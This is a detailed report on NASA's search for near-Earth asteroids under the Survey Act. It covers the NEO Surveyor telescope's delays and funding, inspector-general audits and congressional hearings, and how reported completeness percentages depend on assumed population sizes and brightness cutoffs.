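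Nobody has yet tested short-notice warning on an asteroid large enough to do serious damage. By the start of 2026 astronomers had discovered 11 objects before they hit Earth, two of them with ATLAS. The largest was 5 or 6 m across, and the longest notice was 21 hours. Chow and colleagues estimate that Rubin will discover one or two more a year, typically a day and a half before impact, but these will be only about 4 percent of the impactors larger than 1 m.

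A warning service also has no end point. ATLAS protects people only on the nights when it is running, so NASA cannot report progress toward completing it, as it can for a survey with a 90 percent goal.

### Whether 140 m was the right priority

Critics of the limit can argue that people are much more likely to experience a smaller impact. Even at the low rate implied by telescope counts, the chance of another Chelyabinsk-sized impact in an 80-year lifetime is about 43 percent, compared with about 0.3 percent for an impact by an asteroid larger than 140 m. Asteroids well below the limit can also kill on a large scale. According to Sandia LabNews, Mark Boslough, who co-wrote the 2013 airburst study, said that a Tunguska-sized explosion directly over a big city could kill hundreds of thousands of people or even a million.

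The case for the limit starts from expected harm. At the same speed and density, a 140 m asteroid carries about 400 times the energy of the Chelyabinsk one, and most small airbursts happen over the ocean or thinly populated land. In the 2017 risk study, land impacts of all sizes accounted for about 5 percent of the remaining 180 casualties a year, or nine. Even if all of these impacts were ten times as frequent, which goes well beyond the fireball evidence, the figure would be 90, about half of the 170 or so from impacts with global effects. Brown and his colleagues also found that the usual formulas, based on nuclear explosions, overestimate the blast damage from asteroids near the size of Chelyabinsk. This finding lowers the estimated risk, while their finding on frequency raises it.

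That comparison depends on the 2017 team's guess about how many people a global catastrophe would kill. If the guess is ten times too high, global effects cause about 17 casualties a year, and a large excess of small impacts would matter more than anything else in the estimate. The case for 140 m is good, but less secure than the published percentages suggest.

A limit of 140 m still seems sensible for a catalogue. It directs the most expensive telescopes toward asteroids that would take years to deflect, while people can evacuate before a smaller one hits if they have a few days' notice. The weakness of the Survey Act is that it sets a numerical target for the catalogue but none for warning, which it also made part of NASA's general purpose. NASA could set one itself. Chow et al. simulated how many of 343 real impacts since 1994 Rubin would have spotted in advance. NASA could use the same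 method to estimate the share of 20 to 140 m asteroids that existing telescopes should detect at least three days before impact, and publish that figure next to the catalogue's completeness.

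## The space telescope for the 140-metre survey, 2005 to 2026

NASA is building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope with a 50 cm mirror, to do much of the remaining work on the 140 m catalogue. It will launch in September 2027 at the earliest, nearly seven years after the deadline in the Survey Act. Under an earlier name, the Near-Earth Object Camera (NEOCam), the telescope lost three NASA competitions. NASA decided in 2019 to build it anyway, but in 2022 proposed cutting its planned funding for the next year by 77 percent.

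### Why an infrared telescope

Like WISE, NEO Surveyor will detect the heat that asteroids give off. Dark asteroids reflect very little sunlight, but they absorb more of it than pale ones do and so glow at least as brightly in infrared.

Infrared also gives a better diameter, which matters because the Survey Act sets its limit in metres. In 2019 a committee of the National Academies considered a hypothetical asteroid discovered in visible light by the Rubin Observatory, with H = 22, the usual stand-in for 140 m. Typical near-Earth asteroids reflect between 2 and 35 percent of sunlight, so this one could be from 90 to 375 m across, a roughly 70-fold range in volume. Colour measurements would narrow the diameter to between 140 and 240 m. Catalogued values of H can also be wrong by half a magnitude or more, and a half-magnitude error changes the calculated diameter by about a quarter. Astronomers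 can calculate a diameter from an asteroid's heat without using H.

Earth's atmosphere blocks many infrared wavelengths, so NEO Surveyor has to be in space. NASA will place it 1.5 million km from Earth in the direction of the Sun. From there it will search the sky between 45 and 120 degrees from the Sun, on both sides, according to Grav and Mainzer. The asteroids most likely to hit Earth have orbits similar to Earth's and often appear in the sunward part of that range, where the Sun's glare hampers ground-based telescopes. NEO Surveyor won't be able to observe within 45 degrees of the Sun, so an asteroid like the Chelyabinsk one could still arrive without warning.

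The telescope also has to be cold, or its own heat would hide the faint glow of the asteroids. A sunshade about 6 m long and the distance from Earth will keep it cold without coolant or refrigerators, according to the Japanese space news site sorae's *小惑星を探す望遠鏡の巨大な日よけ NASA宇宙望遠鏡「NEOサーベイヤー」の組み立て進む* (2026). WISE used up its main coolant within months in 2010, whereas NEO Surveyor may have to observe for 12 years. *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (2023) describes an observing schedule that will also follow each object long enough to tell near-Earth asteroids from more distant ones.

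### Three losses to science missions

NASA considered an infrared telescope in its 2007 report to Congress but had no money for a new programme. Astronomers who wanted such a telescope had to enter the agency's Discovery competition, in which research teams propose planetary missions within a cost limit and NASA chooses among them mainly on scientific merit.

Amy Mainzer, then at JPL, led NEOCam's bids in three rounds of NASA's Discovery competition, as The Space Review's *One scientist’s 15-year (and counting) quest to save Earth from asteroid impacts* recounts. The first two bids, in 2006 and 2010, failed, but NASA paid for work on infrared detectors after the second. In 2015 NASA chose NEOCam as one of five finalists from the 28 proposals in the third round, and paid each team for a first design study, called Phase A. In January 2017 it selected two other finalists, Lucy and Psyche, but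 extended NEOCam's Phase A so that the team could keep developing the detectors.

Both winners, Lucy and Psyche, were asteroid missions, so the judges had no objection to the subject. Lucy flies past asteroids that share Jupiter's orbit, and Psyche is travelling to a metallic asteroid. Such missions can answer new questions about what asteroids are made of and how they formed. NEOCam would mostly repeat the same few measurements on thousands of objects, and its most useful result would be that nearly all of them will miss Earth. That result matters a lot to the public but less to a panel looking for discoveries. Helping NASA meet a legal target did not count as scientific merit, so the Survey Act gave NEOCam little help in the contest.

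NASA's science priorities also worked against the telescope. The agency takes them from the decadal survey, which the National Academies publish every ten years, and the edition then in force did not mention planetary defence. The academies' 2019 committee concluded that this created "a bias against selection of planetary defense-focused missions", SpaceNews reported. Thomas Zurbuchen, who headed NASA's science directorate, later conceded that he had been among those who did not support the mission because it was not science.

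The judges followed the rules they had. NASA's mistake was to rely on a competition with a different purpose to meet a legal duty, but it had no easy alternative. Even in 2019, after several years of growth, its planetary defence budget was about $150 million a year, and the telescope would cost several times that.

### NASA drops the competition

In December 2018 NASA officials asked the National Academies for advice on the technology, according to Physics Today's *NASA pushes for asteroid detection satellite* (2019). The Academies' committee heard from people with rival designs, including ground-based telescopes and networks of small satellites. It reported in June 2019 that none could match an infrared space telescope on detection or cost, and that such a telescope could meet the Act's goal in about ten years. It also concluded that planetary defence missions should not have to compete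 with science missions, and criticized Congress for giving NASA the task without specific funding.

Lindley Johnson, by then NASA's planetary defence officer, agreed about the telescope but said his programme could not afford the full mission. Much of the programme's money was going to DART, the asteroid deflection test, but DART's costs would fall as its 2021 launch approached. Lori Glaze, NASA's director of planetary science, said NEOCam could come next.

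In July 2019, astronomers discovered the asteroid 2019 OK only shortly before it passed close to Earth. Paul Chodas of CNEOS said that an infrared space telescope would probably have found it earlier if one had been searching for the previous two years, according to *NASA Announces New Mission To Search for Asteroids*. NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, also supported the mission and noted that members of Congress asked him about it at hearings.

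On 23 September Zurbuchen announced that NASA would build the telescope as a directed mission, which the agency assigns without a competition. JPL would lead the project, and Mainzer, who had moved to the University of Arizona, would direct the survey. Zurbuchen estimated the cost at $500 million to $600 million and expected a launch in fiscal 2025 at the earliest. Mainzer said the spacecraft was the same as NEOCam; NASA had changed only the criteria for approving the mission.

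Congress provided the first $35.6 million in fiscal 2020, according to *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*. Congress did not raise the planetary defence budget to cover this, so the money had to come from the rest of the programme.

### The fiscal 2023 cut

By May 2021, when the project was ready for preliminary design, the estimated cost of the whole mission had reached $896 million to $991 million, with launch planned for the first half of 2026. NASA had already given the project less than it requested for fiscal 2021, which lengthened the schedule.

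A much larger cut followed. On 28 March 2022 NASA asked Congress for $39.9 million for NEO Surveyor in fiscal 2023, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023. A year earlier it had projected $174.2 million. *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* compares the two plans:

| Fiscal year | Earlier plan (millions) | March 2022 plan (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $174.2 | $39.9 |
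| 2024 | $184.0 | $75.0 |
| 2025 | $181.7 | $140.0 |
| 2026 | $128.1 | $200.0 |
| 2027 | Not given | $200.0 |

The earlier plan totals $668 million over four years, and the new one $655 million over five. The change would save NASA almost nothing in the long run. It would free about $285 million for other projects in the first three years but delay the telescope's launch by two years.

Pam Melroy, NASA's deputy administrator, said the agency had to set priorities. It was also paying for Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons, and for a plan to bring rocks back from Mars. Mainzer said the telescope had no technical problems and blamed cost overruns in other missions. NEO Surveyor no longer had to win a science competition, but NASA's planetary science division still funded it, so it had to compete with science missions for money every year.

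In April the National Academies published a new decadal survey, which covered planetary defence for the first time and strongly endorsed the telescope. NASA had prepared its budget while the academies were still writing, so the survey did not address the delay.

In June the National Space Society and the Planetary Society, two groups that campaign for space exploration, wrote jointly to the House Appropriations Committee in support of the telescope. The committee then voted to add $55 million, for a total of $94.9 million, and told NASA to launch by 2027 (National Space Society's *NSS Thanks the House Appropriations Committee for $55M to Defend Our Planet*). Later that year Congress passed a NASA authorization act that ordered the agency to work toward a launch by 30 March 2026 "or the earliest practicable date".

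That last phrase gave NASA a way out, and an authorization provides no money. The project received $90 million for fiscal 2023, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. NASA had requested $40 million, down from the $174 million it had projected a year earlier, so Congress restored a little over a third of the cut.

NASA approved the telescope for final design and construction after a review on 29 November 2022, committing to a cost of $1,595.1 million and a launch by June 2028. A spokesperson for Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House science committee, called the delay "unacceptable" and said NEO Surveyor was the only programme NASA was legally required to complete.

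### What the delay cost

Some accounts put the cost at $1.2 billion. One of them, *Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Clears NASA Review, But Two-Year Delay Hikes Cost* (2022), explains that this is the cost of development without the launch. The $1,595.1 million covers the whole mission, including operation in space. The inspector general also gives $1,361.5 million for everything from preliminary design until the telescope is ready to observe. The difference of about $160 million between that and the $1.2 billion is probably the cost of preliminary design, the launch or both.

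The estimate for the whole mission therefore rose by at least $600 million in 18 months. Mainzer attributed the increase to slower funding, and the inspector general blamed unstable funding. But NASA said the new commitment also allowed for technical risks and budget problems outside the project's control, so part of the increase may be a more cautious estimate of the same work. The clearest direct cost of the delay is a $136 million rise in two suppliers' contracts, which JPL had to renegotiate. That increase is larger than the $84 million shortfall in fiscal 2023.

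The delay also prolonged the risk from undiscovered asteroids. By the 2017 risk study's estimates, a new survey would reduce expected casualties by about 100 a year. A two-year delay therefore adds about 200 expected casualties, or $320 million at the 2003 team's value for a life. Most of this estimate depends on a guess about how many people a global catastrophe would kill. Even if the true figure is ten times smaller, the postponement looks like a bad decision, because NASA paid more for the same telescope.

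### The telescope in late 2026

NASA requires NEO Surveyor to find at least two-thirds of potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 140 m in five years of observing, with a goal of 90 percent in 10 to 12 years. Grav and Mainzer reported that the telescope found more than 80 percent in five years in the team's simulations, which leaves some margin if the real telescope performs worse.

The two-thirds requirement and the 90 percent goal fit together. In the exponential model that Harris used for the kilometre goal, finding two-thirds in five years means a decay time of

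τ = 5 / ln(3) ≈ 4.6 years

and the survey reaches 90 percent after

t = 4.6 × ln(10) ≈ 10.5 years

If a survey finds 80 percent of the objects in five years, the same model gives about seven years to reach 90 percent. A real survey would take longer, because the last objects are the hardest to find.

The requirement covers only hazardous asteroids, while the Survey Act covers all near-Earth objects of that size. This difference may have little effect on completeness, since a simulation of the Rubin Observatory gives almost the same figure for both groups.

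The project passed its main design review in February 2025. A month later its reserves were too small to cover all its known risks, partly because of a law that capped federal spending. NASA planned to bring reserve money forward from later years. The project lost only about a month to wildfires near JPL that January. Mainzer told a House hearing in May that the team planned to launch in late 2027, several months before the deadline NASA had set itself (*NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025)).

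Engineers in Utah mounted the telescope on its base frame in September 2025, and the mission was being assembled and tested in May 2026, according to JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026). On 26 October 2026 NASA announced that engineers had finished fitting and testing the solar cells on the sunshade, sorae reports. The 864 cells cover the side facing the Sun and supply up to 2 kilowatts to power the spacecraft. SpaceX will launch the spacecraft on a Falcon 9 rocket under a contract worth about $100 million.

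By mid-November 2026, Congress had not settled the budget for fiscal 2027, NEO Surveyor's launch year. The Trump administration requested $3.9 billion for all of NASA's science, a little over half of the roughly $7.3 billion for fiscal 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved $6 billion and a Senate subcommittee proposed $7.43 billion, according to Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. In its 2022 plan, NASA expected NEO Surveyor to need $200 million in fiscal 2027, which would be about 5 percent of the administration's request for science but less than 3 percent of the Senate subcommittee's proposal.

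### Rubin and the date of 90 percent

The Rubin Observatory is the other new telescope that will add many objects to the catalogue. In June 2025 it released its first images and announced 2,104 new asteroids from about ten hours of test observations. Only seven were near-Earth asteroids, because most asteroids that surveys find are in the main belt.

Kurlander, Bernardinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield*, simulated Rubin's full ten-year survey. They generated a model population of near-Earth objects, calculated each object's position in every planned exposure, and counted it as discovered if Rubin detected it at least twice a night on three nights within two weeks. In the simulation, Rubin found 72.4 percent of the near-Earth objects larger than 140 m and 72.7 percent of the hazardous ones. It made just over half of its discoveries above 140 m in the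 first two years.

The simulation started with an empty catalogue, so adding the objects that other surveys have already found would raise the total. But Kurlander and colleagues assumed that the software would recognize 95 percent of the objects with enough detections, and they ignored how hard it is to spot asteroids in crowded star fields. The experts who advised the National Academies in 2019 were less optimistic, expecting Rubin to find 50 to 60 percent by itself and about 77 percent together with other searches. The committee concluded that even a second Rubin, used only for asteroids, would not reach 90 percent. In 2007 NASA had expected Rubin and Pan-STARRS together to reach 90 percent by 2026.

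NASA has often said that the survey would take about 30 more years without NEO Surveyor. Its officials gave that estimate in January 2020 and again in December 2022. In May 2025 it was still at least 30 years, so the estimated time remaining had not fallen after more than five years of searching. The 2020 and 2022 estimates assume that discoveries continue at the current rate. Rubin should raise that rate, so those estimates overstate how much of the improvement will come from the space telescope.

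NASA forecasts that, with NEO Surveyor, the 140-metre survey will reach its goal 10 to 12 years after the telescope's launch. That would be between 2037 and 2039 for a launch in September 2027, or between 2038 and 2040 for one in June 2028. When NASA still hoped to launch in 2025, the expected date was about 2035.

The two telescopes together might be faster. Suppose that by the mid-2030s Rubin has found 73 percent of the hazardous asteroids and NEO Surveyor 80 percent. If the asteroids that one misses were no harder than average for the other, the share that both miss would be

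0.27 × 0.20 ≈ 0.05

and astronomers would know about 95 percent. If NEO Surveyor found only the two-thirds that NASA requires, the total would still be 91 percent. These figures are too high to the extent that both telescopes miss the same asteroids, such as those on orbits that seldom bring them close to Earth. But Rubin tends to miss dark asteroids, which are the ones an infrared telescope detects best. Reaching 90 percent around 2035 is therefore possible if both surveys go well, and the late 2030s are a safer guess.

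## Audits, academy reviews and annual reports, 2010 to 2026

In August 2022, Congress amended the Survey Act to require NASA to report to it every year until astronomers have found 90 percent of the asteroids above 140 m. The requirement is in the notes to a section of the U.S. Code titled *Maintaining use through at least 2030*, which is otherwise about the International Space Station. Each report must cover the work of NASA's planetary defence office, the state of the space telescope, cooperation with other countries, spending, and progress toward 90 percent. The first was due in February 2023, so if the survey finishes in the late 2030s, NASA will have written at least 15 reports.

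The amendment does not require NASA to estimate when it will finish or what finishing will cost. Congress asked for a proposed budget in the original Act, but NASA left it out of its 2007 report. Congress asked for one again in 2017. Since 2022, the annual report has had to cover past spending but not future budgets. Members of Congress can therefore learn each year how far behind the survey is, but not necessarily how much money would speed it up.

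Anyone can follow the number of known near-Earth objects between reports. The Minor Planet Center publishes observations in less than 24 hours, according to the National Research Council, JPL keeps discovery statistics online, and ESA publishes totals in a monthly newsletter. An auditor or a congressional aide needs only the number found and the estimated total to compare NASA's progress with the goal set in law.

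### The 2010 academy report

In *Defending Planet Earth*, the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the search for asteroids and ways to deflect them. It blamed the slow start of the 140-metre survey on the administration, which had not budgeted new money for it, and on Congress, which had not approved any.

*NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), by the NASA Office of Inspector General, summarizes two ways the council described to reach 90 percent by 2030. The council recommended combining a space telescope with ground-based ones if speed mattered most, or using only large ground-based telescopes if cost did. NASA chose the faster option, but it took nine years to commit to the space telescope and now expects to finish in the late 2030s.

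The council also wanted the United States to organize an international body to plan for impacts. Two groups backed by the United Nations now do this work: the International Asteroid Warning Network and a forum where space agencies plan deflection missions. A UN working group had recommended closer cooperation too, so the council probably deserves only part of the credit.

Another recommendation was to support radar observations at Arecibo and Goldstone, a NASA antenna site in California. NASA awarded grants worth more than $16 million for Arecibo in 2011 and 2013, but the telescope collapsed in December 2020. The NASA Office of Inspector General attributes the collapse to a lack of maintenance, inspection and repair. *From Detection to Deflection* (2025), a hearing background paper from the House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics, states that Goldstone's radar is about one-fifteenth as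 sensitive as Arecibo's was. NASA planned to take Goldstone's main dish out of service for two years from 2026. Radar does not find new asteroids, so the loss of Arecibo did not affect the completeness figure that NASA reports.

### The 2014 audit

NASA's inspector general audited the asteroid programme between September 2013 and August 2014. The programme's budget had grown from $4 million to $40 million in five years, but one executive still ran it from headquarters with no staff of his own. In fiscal 2013 he oversaw 64 grants, contracts and other awards. He picked the reviewers who judged proposals, recommended the winners and then monitored their work. By his account, nobody had ever overruled his recommendations. The auditors found no fraud, but warned that giving one person all these tasks increased the risk of it.

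The NASA Office of Inspector General also found signs of weak oversight in how NASA spent the money. NASA had just awarded LINEAR $6.5 million over five years, although LINEAR's discoveries had fallen steeply and its main telescope had closed. The executive explained that the money also paid for testing a new military telescope. But the military was about to move that telescope to Australia, and NASA had no agreement to use it there. The auditors thought three other large grants should have been contracts, which would have given NASA more control over the work. The executive said he lacked the staff for the formal process of awarding contracts.

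The Survey Act had set a target percentage and a deadline, but the programme had no milestones, schedule or cost estimates for meeting them. The programme's executive described its main objective as finding as many asteroids as possible as quickly as possible. Managers could not tell the auditors what resources they needed. Without milestones, NASA also could not officially be behind schedule before the 2020 deadline.

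The auditors made five recommendations:

- set up a formal programme with a strategic plan, a schedule and cost estimates
- fix the weak financial controls
- work out how many staff the programme needed
- plan formal partnerships with other agencies and countries
- make NASA-funded observatories coordinate their searches

NASA accepted all five recommendations and promised to carry them out by September 2015. The auditors sent their report to the appropriations committees and to four committees that write authorization laws, according to AIP's *Congress Passes Short Term Funding Bill; NASA’s Near-Earth Objects Program Faulted* (2014). AIP pointed out that one of the main findings, that NASA would miss the 2020 goal, was already four years old.

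In January 2016 NASA created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, and officials cited the audit to justify it. This is the clearest case of a review leading to a change. In 2022 Congress required NASA to keep the office. NASA also signed agreements with the Space Force, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. It wrote a procedure for alerting the government when an asteroid larger than 10 m has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. The head of NASA's science directorate told Congress that the agency first used the procedure for asteroid 2024 YR4 (Fox 2025).

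The recommendation on staffing had less effect. The executive had told the auditors that the programme needed at least four to six full-time positions. But the auditors asked NASA only to analyse how many people it needed, so NASA could comply without hiring anyone.

### The 2020 audit

In September 2020 NASA's inspector general reviewed the agency's planetary science missions as a whole and recommended, among other things, that NASA work with Congress and request money to complete the 140-metre survey. NASA agreed, and the inspector general's office later noted that the agency had committed funding to NEO Surveyor in fiscal 2023.

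The audit probably had little to do with that decision. NASA had announced the telescope a year before the audit and proposed the fiscal 2023 cut 18 months after it. The agency made its firm commitment in November 2022, after Congress had objected to the delay.

Congress also stated in the 2022 law that cost overruns on other planetary missions should not cause NASA to delay the telescope, but it worded this as an opinion rather than an order.

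### The hearing of May 2025

On 15 May 2025 the House space subcommittee held a hearing on NASA's planetary defence strategy. The first question in the background paper was how much progress NASA had made on the Survey Act. Astronomers had found about 44 percent of the objects the Act covers by late 2024, according to the paper, which took the figure from the annual report NASA had sent Congress in March.

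Brian Babin, who chaired the full science committee, used the figure in his opening statement: "Nearly 20 years after the Act's passage, only 44 percent" of the objects had been identified. Inside Outer Space reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Haridopolos, also quoted it and called it less than half of the goal. Congress had the figure because of the reporting duty. Fox, NASA's witness, did not give a percentage in her written testimony.

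Members of both parties supported planetary defence at the hearing on NASA's strategy for it, but the Democrats were more worried about NASA's budget. Foushee (2025), in *Ranking Member Foushee's Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA's Planetary Defense Strategy*, said the hearing would normally have been part of the committee's periodic oversight. She spent most of her statement on the administration's proposed 47 percent cut to NASA's science funding, which pays for the asteroid search. Lofgren (2025), in *From Detection to Deflection*, said she was less concerned that day about an asteroid impact than about other long-term harm.

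The 44 percent figure made it easy to show that NASA was late, but it did not establish what should be done about the delay. Haridopolos told the hearing that "help is on the way" in the form of NEO Surveyor, which NASA had approved more than two years earlier.

### The 2025 audit

The inspector general published another audit of planetary defence in June 2025. The coordination office still had only one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor and part-time staff. That count slightly overstates the lack of progress since 2014, because the office had averaged about 4.5 full-time equivalents since 2016, within the range the executive asked for in 2014. But by fiscal 2023 its budget had reached $135.5 million, more than three times the 2014 figure, and it had taken on space missions and work with other agencies.

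In July 2023 NASA's own policy office had already drafted a report on the coordination office's shortages of staff and money, but it did not release the report because it expected senior managers to object. In September the coordination office proposed two new posts and a higher rank for its head. Officials discussed the plan with managers in March 2024, but nothing had happened by January 2025. One official said that other positions in the science directorate were ahead in the queue for promotion. In March 2025 NASA announced that it was closing the policy office.

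The auditors attributed part of the problem to planetary defence's position in NASA's science directorate, where it provides a public service while the other programmes mostly do exploration. One proposed remedy is to move it out of NASA. David's *NASA or the Space Force* quotes Peter Garretson, a defence analyst who wants the Space Force to take over. Schweickart, who criticized NASA's 2007 report, objects that the public would not trust impact warnings from any country's military.

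The auditors also praised NASA's aim of finding 90 percent of objects larger than 140 m by 2020 as an example of an effective goal, because it had a measure, a target and a date. They contrasted it with a goal in NASA's 2023 strategy to "increase NASA contributions to international cooperation", which had none of these. NASA had little or no way to track progress on four of the strategy's eight goals, and some offices did not know which tasks were theirs. However, NASA had missed the 140 m goal by a wide margin, although the target and date made the failure easy to detect.

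The completeness figure can also hide a slowdown, because any new discovery raises it if the population estimate stays the same. The NASA Office of Inspector General put completeness at 24 percent in September 2014 (its 2014 audit had put it at only about 10 percent) and 45 percent in April 2025, and gave NASA's reforms most of the credit. But surveys found nearly 500 objects larger than 140 m in 2014 and only about 400 in 2024. With an estimated population of 25,000, the increase of 21 percentage points represents about 5,250 discoveries in ten and a half years, or 500 a year. Astronomers would have reached 45 percent by continuing at the 2014 rate, so these figures do not show that the new office sped up the search.

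At 400 discoveries a year, completeness rises by 1.6 percentage points annually, so getting from 45 to 90 percent would take another 28 years. The auditors found that the equipment NASA used for its surveys was more than 21 years old on average, and that two Pan-STARRS cameras needed replacing. New telescopes should raise the discovery rate, but the older ones will then have many more objects to follow up.

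### What NASA did about the findings

Some of the problems that auditors found in 2014 had gone by 2025, but others had not.

| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters staff | One executive | One full-time civil servant, a contractor and part-time help |
| Formal agreements with other federal agencies | None | Four |
| Procedure for alerting the government | None | In force, and first used in January 2025 |
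| Planning | No milestones or cost estimates | A strategy with 42 actions, but no detailed long-range plan |
| Organized as a standard NASA programme | No | No |

NASA made the changes that needed little new money, such as creating an office, signing agreements and writing a procedure. It did not add enough permanent posts, which would have meant competing with other parts of the science directorate. The inspector general can recommend such posts but cannot fund them. The programme's budget had already grown from $4 million to $40 million before the 2014 audit.

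In 2025 the auditors made six recommendations. NASA agreed to five and partly agreed to the sixth, which was to review whether its overloaded antenna network could receive all of NEO Surveyor's data. It promised to complete that review, set up a new management structure for the office and adopt better ways of tracking progress by the end of March 2026. By the end of November it was to show that it was supporting stable funding for the telescope and to look at how older observatories could help with follow-up.

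These promises left NASA a lot of discretion, because it would fund the telescope while keeping a "balanced science portfolio" and would work on the observatories only if money was available. By December 2026 five of the six deadlines had passed, but there was no clear public evidence that NASA had met them. Its record with the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, offers a rough guide. NASA had carried out 72 percent of the recommendations the office made five years earlier, compared with a government-wide average of 77 percent, according to a letter from the office quoted in NASA Watch (2026).

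The remaining recommendation, for a long-range plan, matters most for future funding. Budget projections in the 2025 audit show planetary defence spending falling sharply after fiscal 2027, once NASA has built NEO Surveyor. The coordination office told the auditors that it could not plan new missions without knowing its budget, and managers in the science directorate said they could not set future funding without a detailed plan. NASA has promised to write the plan by the end of March 2027, about six months before NEO Surveyor's earliest launch date.

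## How the reported completeness changed, 2000 to 2026

The reported completeness at 140 m rose from less than 4 percent in late 2007 to 45 percent in August 2025. Astronomers roughly tripled the number of known objects in that time, which alone would have raised completeness to only about 11 percent. The rest of the rise came from NASA reducing its estimate of the total population from about 100,000 objects to about 25,000.

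| Goal | Year | Known | Assumed population | Share found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 2000 | 410 | 900 | 46% | Morrison |
| 1 km | 2008 | 742 | 940 | 79% | Harris |
| 1 km | 2011 | 911 | 981 | 93% | Mainzer and colleagues |
| 1 km | 2020 | 898 | 940 | 96% | Harris and Chodas |
| 1 km | 2022 | 854 | 936 | 91% | *NEOMOD 2* |
| 1 km | 2025 | 874 | 924 | 95% | NASA |
| 140 m | 2007 | Not given | 20,000 (hazardous only) | Under 4% | Yeomans |
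| 140 m | 2009 | Not given | Not given | About 15% | Officials |
| 140 m | 2014 | Not given | Not given | About 10% | Inspector general's 2014 audit |
| 140 m | 2014 | Not given | Not given | 24% | Inspector general's 2025 audit |
| 140 m | 2023 | 10,502 | 22,800 | 46% | Nugent and colleagues |
| 140 m | 2025 | 11,373 | About 25,400 | 45% | NASA |

Reported completeness at 140 m fell from 15 percent in 2009 to 10 percent in 2014. A later audit reported more than double the 2014 figure.

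### The effect of the assumed population

Grav and Mainzer list how many asteroids with H below 22, the usual stand-in for a diameter of at least 140 m, astronomers had found by the end of various years. They took all the magnitudes from the 2023 catalogue, so the counts are comparable. Dividing the counts by a fixed population separates the effect of discoveries on completeness from the effect of new population estimates.

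| End of year | Known, H below 22 | Share of 100,000 | Share of 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2,504 | 3% | 10% |
| 2010 | 4,742 | 5% | 19% |
| 2013 | 5,909 | 6% | 24% |
| 2022 | 10,334 | 10% | 41% |

The 24 percent in the 2025 audit matches the last column, so the auditors probably combined the old count with the newer population estimate. Yeomans's figure fits the larger population, since astronomers knew of roughly 3,600 of these objects in late 2007. The 10 percent in the 2014 audit fits neither column and would require a population of about 60,000, while the 15 percent given in 2009 would require about 29,000. Some officials may have counted only hazardous objects, but without a stated population these two figures are of little use for measuring progress.

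The population estimate has moved both up and down. In 2011 Mainzer's team put the number of near-Earth asteroids larger than 100 m at 20,500 ± 3,000, which implies about 14,000 larger than 140 m. The 2017 risk study raised the estimate for 140 m to 25,000. *NEOMOD 3* lowered it again in 2024, to 20,000 ± 2,000. If NASA adopted that number, its completeness figure would rise from 45 to 57 percent with no new discoveries.

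### What a brightness cut leaves out

An asteroid with H = 22 is about 265 m across if its albedo is 0.04 and about 106 m across if its albedo is 0.25, so the darker one has about 16 times the volume. An asteroid 140 m across with the lower albedo has an H of about 23.4, so a count that stops at H = 22 leaves it out even after astronomers have found it.

According to Grav and Mainzer, about 40 percent of near-Earth objects of a given size are dark, with albedos below 0.1. At least that share of the asteroids just above 140 m must therefore be too faint for the brightness cut.

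The count also includes pale asteroids smaller than 140 m, and the two errors nearly cancel in the total. *NEOMOD 2* implies about 21,000 objects with H below 22, close to the 20,000 larger than 140 m in *NEOMOD 3*, which uses albedos from infrared data. Nugent and colleagues also found that the two models give similar impact rates. The H cutoff matters more for judging which asteroids remain undiscovered, because visible-light telescopes find pale asteroids more easily. Those still undiscovered are more often dark, and therefore larger than their brightness suggests.

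To be sure of finding 90 percent of the asteroids larger than 140 m, a survey has to search for fainter objects. Grav and Mainzer use H = 23 as the limit, based on an earlier analysis of albedos. According to *NEOMOD 3*, a survey could also reach the goal by finding every object brighter than H = 22.2, or more than 90 percent of those brighter than H = 24.

The amount of work remaining depends heavily on the choice of limit. Grav and Mainzer estimated about 39,500 objects brighter than H = 23, of which astronomers knew 13,400. Reaching 90 percent would take another 22,000 discoveries, or 30 years at the recent rate of 731 a year. With a limit of H = 22 and Harris and Chodas's smaller population, about 6,700 discoveries remained in mid-2023, which would take 14 years at the previous decade's average of about 490 a year. Both calculations assume a constant rate, although discoveries usually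 slow near the end of a survey. The H = 23 limit is stricter than the law requires because it includes many pale asteroids smaller than 140 m.

### Changes at the kilometre scale

Morrison's count in 2000 used the old kilometre cutoff of H = 18. Astronomers later raised the assumed albedo and moved the cutoff to 17.75, equivalent to a change of about 12 percent in diameter. *NEOMOD 2* implies about 1,160 objects brighter than H = 18 and gives 936 brighter than 17.75, so the new cutoff excluded about a fifth of the population. It also excluded a similar share of the known asteroids, which left the completeness almost unchanged. The assumed total of 900 was a bigger source of error in 2000. With a total of 1,160, Morrison's count of 410 would have meant 35 percent completeness instead of 46, although astronomers have since revised many magnitudes.

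The best average albedo for converting H to diameter is still uncertain. *Debiased albedo distribution for Near Earth Objects* (Morbidelli, Delbo and colleagues, 2020) recommends 0.147. *NEOMOD 3* recommends about 0.15 for the largest objects and 0.18 for those fainter than H = 22, because smaller asteroids seem to be more reflective on average.

The Minor Planet Center also recalculates H as it receives better brightness measurements. Harris and Chodas counted 898 asteroids brighter than H = 17.75 in the August 2020 catalogue. *NEOMOD 2* counted 854 in October 2022, and an update by Harris and Chodas counted 805 in March 2023. All the asteroids remained in the catalogue, but the revised values of H put nearly a hundred of them below the brightness cutoff. Grav and Mainzer found 853 in 2023, so the drop from 854 to 805 may come partly from using a different set of magnitudes. They report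 that the revisions made large asteroids 0.13 magnitudes fainter on average, which reduces the calculated diameter by about 6 percent.

Completeness should hardly change when magnitudes are revised fainter, because the revision lowers both the number known and the estimated total. Harris and Chodas's update still gave a completeness of 96 percent. The percentage is misleading only if someone divides a count from one catalogue by a population calculated from another.

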